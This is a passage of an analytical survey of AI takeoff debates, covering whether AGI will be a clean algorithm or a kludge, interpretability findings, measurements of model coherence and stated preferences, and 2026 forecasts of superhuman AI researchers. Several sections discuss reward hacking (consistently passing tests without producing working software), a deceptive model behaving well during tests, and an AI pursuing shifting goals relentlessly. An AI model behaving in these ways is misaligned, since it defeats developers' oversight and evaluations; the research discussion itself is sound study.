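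Tomasik also discusses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Roughly, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This is a very simple core, with a definition that fits on one line. But no computer can run it, and even a version with limits on time and memory would need an astronomical amount of computation. Tomasik concludes that a practical system needs huge amounts of hardware or a lot of approximations, and probably both. However, the argument doesn't rule out a method that is both simple and efficient, and Byrnes thinks the brain is an example of one.

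Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's early successes as evidence against Hanson's view. In 2015, a single program learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without DeepMind needing an expert on each game. AlphaGo later overtook rival Go programs without most of the special tricks their makers had built up. Tomasik accepts that a general tool can make many specialised ones obsolete at once. But he notes that the Atari program scored 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge* and played *Ms. Pac-Man* worse than humans do, and that Microsoft researchers beat *Ms. Pac-Man* in 2017 by working only on that game. He also thinks success at Go is weak evidence about most real problems, because a Go program can see the whole board and list every legal move.

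Language models have given each side some support. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counted the importance of human content in Hanson's favor, because the most useful systems depend so heavily on imitating people. Hanson's claim about architecture has held up less well. One fairly simple type of network, the transformer, handles language, images and computer code. Byrnes cites a 2020 comparison in which the performance of transformers and an older design, the LSTM, followed different curves as researchers gave them more computing power.

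### Evidence from brains

The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in his 2008 book *Kluge* that the human mind is a clumsy collection of workarounds. Evolution can only modify what already exists. The human spine supports an upright body badly because it descends from the spines of four-legged animals, and Marcus thinks the mind has a similar history. A computer finds a stored item by its address, but human memory depends on cues and context, so people easily confuse similar events and forget things they knew an hour ago.

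*Foom & Doom 1* also starts from the human brain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Someone who wants to control an unfamiliar robot remotely can get much better at it within hours, without any genetic change.

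The two accounts are more compatible than they look, because Marcus describes how adult minds perform and Byrnes describes how they learn. A uniform cortex could easily learn a disorderly collection of habits, and the older structures beneath it could add more disorder. Tomasik accepts that the cortex may use one basic algorithm, since blind people can use their visual cortex to process sound. But the brain also has the basal ganglia for learning from reward and the amygdala for processing fear, and he doubts that one algorithm covers all of this.

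A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia thought Byrnes was looking for the missing ingredient in the wrong place. On this view, the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer, which is to build a large model that predicts the world, but language models lack anything like the structures beneath the cortex. AGI would then be a language model with extra parts attached, which would make it a kludge.

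The size of the genome limits the complexity of the brain's innate design less than it seems to. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes for the whole body. That is far too little to specify the trillions of connections in an adult brain, so most of the detail must come from learning and development. But a 750-megabyte program could still be very complicated. Tomasik points out that thousands of developers work on Microsoft Office, and that evolution refined our DNA over billions of years of trial and error.

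Culture is Hanson and Tomasik's best evidence from humans. Long before they had farming, early humans had brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. As Tomasik says, a person who grew up isolated from society probably couldn't work out general relativity in a lifetime. Individuals also depend on what they have already learned. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed this in 2018 by redrawing a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize its ladders, keys and enemies. The rules stayed the same, but people took much longer to finish.

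People often argue that humans must have a better algorithm because a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of training in seeing and moving. In the comments, Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of a self-driving car's data would be unfair, but said he was making a different point, that AGI doesn't exist yet.

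His better example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, because children created its grammar without one to copy. A commenter responded by citing an experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which simple AI agents, trained together from scratch, began to use symbols with recognisable meanings, though these were far simpler than a human language. But the Nicaraguan children are also good evidence for Noam Chomsky's view that humans have inherited machinery specifically for language. A brain with special machinery for each major ability would be closer to Hanson's picture than to Byrnes's.

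Brains show that one fixed design can learn an enormous range of things, but not that the design is simple enough for a small group to discover, or that it would be superhuman without a culture to learn from.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network produces its answers. Some of the clearest results come from a network that did clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, nine plus five is two. In their 2023 paper *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a 113-hour clock. It memorised those first, and got nearly all the others right only after much more training.

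Nanda and colleagues looked for regular patterns in the network's weights and activity and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. It combined two angles with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* sets how far each step moves around the circle. The network used several values of *w*. Removing the patterns for these values ruined its answers, but removing the others did not. So ordinary training had produced an algorithm that humans could write down.

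*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2024 paper by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, found that several large language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The researchers copied internal activity from one sum into another to see which parts of the model changed the answer, then tested individual neurons on many pairs of numbers. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it fits some other simple pattern. In an invented example, one neuron favours answers from 80 to 89 and another favours answers ending in 5, so together they pick out 85 as the answer to 47 + 38. When the researchers switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to a particular sum, the model became more likely to get that sum wrong.

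In their 2025 paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues compared networks that produced the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used the standard method to train the others to copy those pictures. They then changed one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth. In the trained copy, changing a weight tended to distort unrelated parts of the skull at once. The researchers call this a "fractured entangled representation", and they suspect that large models have it too and are less creative as a result.

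The three studies show that training can produce either kind of mechanism. The network that learned a clean algorithm for clock arithmetic had only that task, with one exact rule, and it kept training long after it had memorised its examples. A language model has to predict text on every subject, and arithmetic is a small part of that. Most real abilities are probably learned in conditions closer to the language model's. This is fairly good evidence that today's most capable systems are tangled.

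This is much weaker evidence about how far such systems can go. A messy mechanism can produce the same behavior as a clean one, so a good score doesn't reveal which one a system has. A model that adds numbers using a mix of heuristics can also use a calculator. None of the three studies tested whether a different learning method could acquire many more skills from the same data, as Byrnes predicts.

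### The record of progress

By 2026, developers had raised AI's scores in many fields with the same few training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, which Epoch AI attributes to models trained to reason at length before they answer. This counts against the strictest version of Hanson's view, in which a project has to master hundreds of kinds of learning separately. The gains are still uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores highest overall on its capabilities index, at 166, and leads in mathematics but not in software engineering.

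The computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on knowledge researchers built in, for instance in chess and speech recognition. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge the successful systems use. A language model's developers don't write rules of grammar for it, but they train it on an immense amount of human writing, so much of what it learns comes from people even though the training method is general.

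Researchers who measure AI progress have trouble separating better algorithms from better data. Several estimates suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Byrnes revised in February 2026, lists three that put the halving time at between six and eight months. At eight months, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years. People usually call this "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the name is misleading because better data also contributes. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge thinks data accounts for a large fraction of it. He says he is relying on experience and doesn't present detailed evidence.

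If Millidge is right, a good part of what looks like better design is accumulated content, as Hanson and Tomasik would expect. Their view fits less well with the results of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which a group at MIT tested many innovations and found that most gave small gains, adding up to less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Most of the past decade's progress came from innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows. So progress hasn't come only from many small tricks, but it has depended heavily on scale, which Byrnes thinks a better method would hardly need.

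Newer architectures such as Mamba perform only about as well as transformers. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most further gains will come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might lie in the whole approach, as Byrnes believes. This similar performance fits both explanations equally well.

Byrnes has kept his view as the scores have risen. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, from July 2026, he argues that reinforcement learning makes only a small, though valuable, change to what a language model has learned from text. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps in a row and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If reinforcement learning raises the 10% to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, about 36%. The model can now solve a problem that it would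 almost never have solved before, even though it could already get each step right some of the time.

Byrnes contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. A teenager who spent many years mastering number theory would eventually write notes that her younger self couldn't understand. Language models still reason in words that people can mostly follow, and Byrnes thinks mathematicians who already know the background can absorb the models' new results quickly. A commenter answered that human mathematicians also make most discoveries by rearranging familiar ideas around one small new one. This is a good reply for single discoveries. If a system could make thousands of them in a row, each building on the last, it might eventually produce a new field without taking a large step.

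The evidence so far supports a middle position. A short, general training method can produce broad ability, so Hanson was probably wrong about how little architecture matters. But the method has worked best with a vast stock of human content, so he and Tomasik were right about the importance of content, which Yudkowsky underrated. There is no evidence yet that kludges have reached a limit, or that they can keep improving indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that AI companies have little reason to gamble on a new method while language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stopped, they could quickly give a promising new method all the computing power they already own. A cleaner design might therefore come from the companies that built the kludges rather than from the small group that Byrnes imagines.

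### What would change minds

Byrnes admits he finds it hard to turn the limitation he sees in language models into predictions about what they won't do. His company test is the most concrete standard he has offered. The strongest evidence against his view would be a system based on a language model founding several successful businesses in unrelated industries, with no human help and no special training for any of them. One business would be weaker evidence, because the system's developers might have gathered the data or built the simulation for it beforehand, as in the restaurant example.

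Hanson and Tomasik would have to reconsider if a small team trained a program from scratch on a few ordinary processors, without a large collection of human text, and it learned a language and then several difficult professions within weeks. The program would also have to outperform systems trained on far more data in those professions. Another AlphaZero wouldn't be enough, because Tomasik already attributes such successes to the simplicity of the games.

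## Whether more capable systems behave more coherently

Soares expects a mind to become more consistent as it becomes more capable, while Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory predicts the opposite. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey recorded only people's impressions, but researchers have since tested AI models directly. Some tests measure whether a model repeats its mistakes or makes a new one each time, and others measure whether its stated preferences fit a single ranking. A model can be consistent in one way but not the other.

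### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave models the same questions many times and split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has bias. A scale that shows a different weight each time you put the same bag of flour on it has variance. For a model, bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is the amount its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

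error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0. A model whose answers scatter but are right on average scores 1.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's squared error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. Suppose a model's temperature forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10. A newer model's forecasts are only 0.5 degrees too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its squared bias is 0.25 and its variance is 0.64, so its error-incoherence is 0.64 ÷ 0.89, or 0.72. The newer model has lower bias and lower variance, but its error-incoherence is about seven times as high.

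For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average prediction. Variance is the average divergence between that average prediction and the individual predictions. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

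For programming tasks, they recorded which of a task's automated tests the model's code passed on each run. If the code passes a given test with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so:

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *p*

A test that the code passes in 27 of 30 runs scores 0.9, and one that it passes in 3 of 30 runs scores 0.1. For a whole programming task, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass one of the model's failed tests, chosen at random.

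### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and repaired real software (SWE-bench). They also answered questions about their attitudes to things like being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the score includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance.

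Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This happened in every type of task, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding. Difficulty could explain it, because models think longer about hard questions, so the researchers compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

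The effect of size was less clear. The researchers sorted the general-knowledge questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model spent on them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Accuracy improved in every group, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance, as it did with the temperature forecasts. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on these questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

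The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here *x* is a position given by four numbers, *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* sets how sharply the surface curves in each direction. Hägele and colleagues ran the real optimiser 20,000 times and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict its next step, digit by digit. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks did better, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

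This experiment is less relevant to the question than it looks. The networks always chose their most probable next digit, so a network would take the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points, not repeated attempts. Small networks also got stuck partway, which lowered their variance but did not make them pursue the goal more consistently than networks that got closer to the bottom.

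Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell as 1/E, where E is the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. By the same rule, averaging four of the newer model's temperature forecasts would cut its variance from 0.64 to 0.16 and its error-incoherence from 0.72 to 0.39. Averaging 32 forecasts would cut its error-incoherence to 0.07. But an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

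Raising a model's reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4. A larger budget on every question gives the model more chances to detect its mistakes, whereas an attempt that happens to run long may be long because it has gone wrong. This difference could explain the apparent conflict with the main finding.

### What the score leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that none of this measures the coherence of a model's goals. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, even though its errors would almost always be small. A broken machine that gave the same answer to everything would score 0. The critique also notes that the small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence of misaligned goals.

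Random behaviour can even be the best way to pursue a goal. Anyone who always opens with rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to an opponent who notices, so a perfect player chooses at random. A commenter on the critique pointed out that a measure like this one would count such a player as highly incoherent.

One of the researchers replied that the name had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The researchers had not studied whether the mistakes within a single attempt fit together. This is a large omission, because an AI could choose a new goal at the start of each attempt and pursue it relentlessly. It would look incoherent across attempts, but any single attempt could be dangerous. The researcher also agreed that they had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

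Another commenter thought the results were evidence about goals. A highly competent AI with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like a game-playing program that learned to run to the right when it was supposed to collect a coin. An AI that picked its goals at random would probably switch goals halfway through a task and accomplish little. Inconsistent failures would then be evidence that an AI was not competently pursuing the wrong goal. This reasoning is sound, but the commenter admitted that the evidence is extremely weak. Most of the questions tested knowledge or skill, which gives a model with bad goals little chance to act on them. A deceptive model would also have a reason to behave well during tests.

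Other critics accept the measurements but explain them differently. One considered the main result trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But mistakes can be consistent, as when a pupil who never carries the one gets long sums wrong in the same way every time. In the programming measure, failing a test more often lowers the score.

A better objection is that longer attempts at the same question may scatter more because of the question, whichever model is answering. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly reach only one of the options, while a long argument can reach several. Comparing attempts at one question doesn't rule this out, so the experiment shows that long reasoning and scatter go together but not that the reasoning causes the scatter.

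Error-incoherence may also combine three different failures, according to another critic:

- The agent loses track of something it read early in a long task.
- It never looks for information it needs, though a single search would find it.
- It has all the information and still chooses badly, because training gave it poor values for that situation.

The critic suggests repeating the important information just before the decision, and separately prompting the agent to investigate before it acts. Any failures that remain after both changes would be bad choices. The critic predicts that lost information explains most of the scatter. If so, the experiments mainly measured forgetting, and a mind could forget less without changing its goals.

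### When the training objective is wrong

Hägele and colleagues can only measure bias when they know the right answer, which excludes open-ended goals. Their most important limit is that they chose tasks where, as far as they could tell, the training objective matched what people wanted. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = shortfall from the training objective + error in the objective itself

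The error in the objective can persist when the AI's own shortfall disappears. Suppose a company wants working software but rewards its AI for passing tests. At first the AI's shortfall is 2, the error in the objective is 1, and the variance is 4. The squared bias is (2 + 1)² = 9, so error-incoherence is 4 ÷ (9 + 4), or about 0.31. A much more capable successor has a shortfall of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04, but the error in the objective is still 1 because the company still rewards passing tests. The squared bias is now (0.1 + 1)² = 1.21, and error-incoherence is 0.04 ÷ (1.21 + 0.04), or about 0.03. Almost all the remaining error comes from consistently passing the tests without producing working software.

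The researchers worry about an AI that very consistently does the wrong thing because people accidentally trained it to. Their results allow for such an AI, and they conclude that reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted, deserves relatively more attention. MIRI also worries about drives that nobody intended to reward, but the experiments provide little evidence about those.

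### Whether stated preferences fit one ranking

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome in each pair they preferred. They drew the pairs from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders.

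They then looked for circular preferences like the pizza eater's, which make a money pump possible. A model that chose at random between each pair of options would have a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options. The rate fell as models scored higher on general-knowledge questions, and it was below 1% in the largest models.

They also gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is:

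P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The closer these predictions are to the model's actual choices, the better a single scale describes its preferences. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems" emerge as models grow.

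The method can't detect what Thornley calls a preferential gap, because the model is only allowed to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika's team treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but a person with a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album might also pick the album every time if forced to choose.

The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated a study whose prompt asked for advice, always listed the answers in the same order, and named its moral dilemmas without describing them. With a better prompt, all four OpenAI models gave utilitarian answers to the trolley dilemma, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several. A poor prompt can therefore make models look more different than they are, though testing with only one good prompt can miss how easily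 their answers change.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave newer models a harder test. They took outcomes from the same collection and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make a seven-step ladder. In an invented example, the ladder might run from a few surviving frogs of a rare species to the species' full recovery. A model that prefers a small breeding population of frogs to a new museum, and full recovery to a small population, should also prefer full recovery to the museum.

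An AI model wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and another AI model checked that the order of the steps was clear. This left 100 ladders, and the researchers compared each one with 30 fixed outcomes. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the ladder's outcome over the fixed one never fell as the steps improved. When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They passed only 59.5% of the comparisons with fixed outcomes on average.

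| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 mini beat the full GPT-5.4 whether or not the models reasoned first, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, matched GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5 worse.

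The pass rate makes the inconsistency look larger than it is, because a single dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six moves up a ladder independently had an 8% chance of a dip, a model would pass about 61% of ladders (0.92⁶). The test also favors models whose choices depend little on how many frogs survive. A model that always chose the frogs would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step.

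Still, the failures are partly systematic. The step on the ladder helped predict choices that the researchers had held back, and results varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from.

The two studies are compatible. Most groups of three drawn from 500 unrelated outcomes contain large differences in value, so even a rough ranking produces few cycles. Ladders put similar outcomes next to each other, where a rough ranking fails. Capable models seem to rank outcomes well approximately, but not as precisely as expected utility requires.

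### Whether preferences guide what a model does

A ranking could also have no effect outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. A fitted ranking predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won.

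Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low, and other AI models judged them without knowing which was which. The version for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. Work from prompts that urged the model to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect real differences.

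This shows that a consistent ranking isn't enough to establish that a model wants something in the sense that worries Soares, but the models may still want things. A surgeon may care far more about one charity than another and still operate equally well whichever one receives the fee. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. That work beat work done with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. So the stakes could affect their work, at least where training had probably taught them to avoid harm.

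### Longer tasks

The strongest everyday evidence for growing coherence is that AI models now finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. An agent that forgot what it was doing every ten minutes couldn't complete a day's programming. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* found it absurd to suggest that capable agents were becoming less coherent while the whole industry was trying to get them to do longer tasks.

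Both trends can be real, because models can make fewer scattered errors each year even as those errors make up a growing share of the total. Another commenter proposed separating "absolute coherence", the ability to combine many actions towards an end, from "relative coherence", which is how well a system uses its parts compared with how well it could use them after small changes. Google can do far more than it could with ten employees, but it probably also has more teams that duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Completing longer tasks is evidence of absolute coherence, but it is weak evidence about Soares's claim that a mind will iron out its wrinkles, which concerns relative coherence.

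It may not matter much whether size alone makes models coherent because, as another participant in the discussion argued, coherence could come from extra training, a better harness or a completely different design.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They criticise a definition under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour. By this definition, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze is more goal-directed than one that wanders at random.

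The definition works poorly when the mouse's choices make no difference. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that wanders does as well as one determined to get there. It is also unclear how narrowly to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals would lead it down the same path. With a second mouse, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

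Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter. A mouse might find cheese by looking for anything yellow, without any concept of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and gave their raw weights to another program. It identified which task a network had learned no better than chance. This demonstration is weak because raw weights are a particularly hard way to examine a network, and researchers usually study its activity while it works.

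Their argument is convincing against a single score for how goal-directed a system is, but much less so against tests for a stated goal. Anyone can repeat a test that moves the cheese and checks whether the mouse follows it. They concede that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They also describe work by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a model can do and then checks how fully it uses that ability on a task. This helps distinguish a model that can't reach a goal from one that isn't using its full ability to reach it.

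### Separating noisy execution from inconsistent goals

An experiment on this would have to give an agent a real choice of goals. For instance, it could tell the agent to make a simulated town a better place to live over ten years, with enough money for either a hospital or a railway. Suppose that in 100 runs from the same starting point, half the towns get a hospital and half get a railway. Error-incoherence can't be calculated, because neither choice is the right answer, and the split alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent has inconsistent goals. The agent might instead be making mistakes with its orders, forgetting its plans, or indifferent between the two.

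Three changes would separate these possibilities. A reliable program would carry out every order exactly, to rule out errors in execution. The agent would see its instructions and earlier decisions before each new decision, so that it couldn't forget them. Then, with the hospital half built and no new facts about the town, the agent could pay to demolish it and start on the railway. An indifferent agent would refuse, and so would one that had a preferential gap and followed Thornley's policy. An agent with inconsistent goals would sometimes accept, and might later pay to switch back.

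The result would be the share of the budget that the agent spent undoing its own work. This avoids much of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection because nobody would need to decide exactly what the agent wanted, though someone would still have to judge what counts as undoing. If the share fell steadily from weaker models to stronger ones, that would be evidence that coherence grows with capability, while a rise would favour the hot mess theory. Testing Soares's own prediction would also require a group of agents that were allowed to examine their record and rewrite their standing instructions. He would expect those agents to notice the waste and stop it, even if equally capable agents without that permission did not.

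## How long the messy stage might last

Soares describes a kludge that eventually cleans up its own design, but he gives no dates. His account covers two periods that people often conflate. The first lasts from today until the first superintelligence of any design, and the second from then until hard superintelligence. Most forecasts address only the first period, so an early date for superintelligence doesn't imply a short messy stage. If a kludge became superintelligent in 2028 and took forty years to clean up its design, people would live alongside a messy superintelligence until 2068. Byrnes's new algorithm would produce nearly the opposite pattern, with a wait of up to 25 years followed by very rapid progress.

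### From automated coders to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is roughly the equivalent for research. The company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
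- A *top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence comes last because it has to surpass the best experts, while a TED-AI only has to match them. All of these tests measure only performance, so a kludge could pass them.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder in mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's in mid-2030. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 and Lifland's had been early 2032.

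In August, the AI Futures Project added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

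The present uplift is hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the true figure in August was 1.1, the same calculation gives 38 months, less than a year and a half longer than the original estimate. The doubling time matters more, since raising it from five months to ten would double the original wait to three and a half years.

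The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They compared several methods:

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
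|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste (judgement about which research to do) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

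The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence, a lot of it from Anthropic. The February date is especially fragile. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. Keeping only the runs that match this acceleration means relying on the fastest few runs of a model that has just made a bad prediction. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a slower pace in May, the model gave later dates. They investigated what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

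The gaps between milestones are also short in these forecasts. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and TED-AI has about an even chance of arriving before 2028, the gap between them could easily be a few months. In August, Brendan Halstead adjusted the model because he thought real research has more steps than any such model includes. He made progress from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

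All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, although AI companies paused some training and shelved a release in 2026.

### Other forecasts, with other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported much later dates. To count as AGI, an AI had to do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction).

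This demanding definition doesn't explain the disagreement with the AI Futures Project. A TED-AI has to match top experts, which is generally harder than beating nine professionals in ten, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, months before METR's estimate. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

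In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker question requires one system to pass a few specific tests, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so it could stay unresolved even after AI has taken over most office work.

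People who follow AI closely also disagree about the November forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to METR's report and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility.

### How quickly software could improve itself

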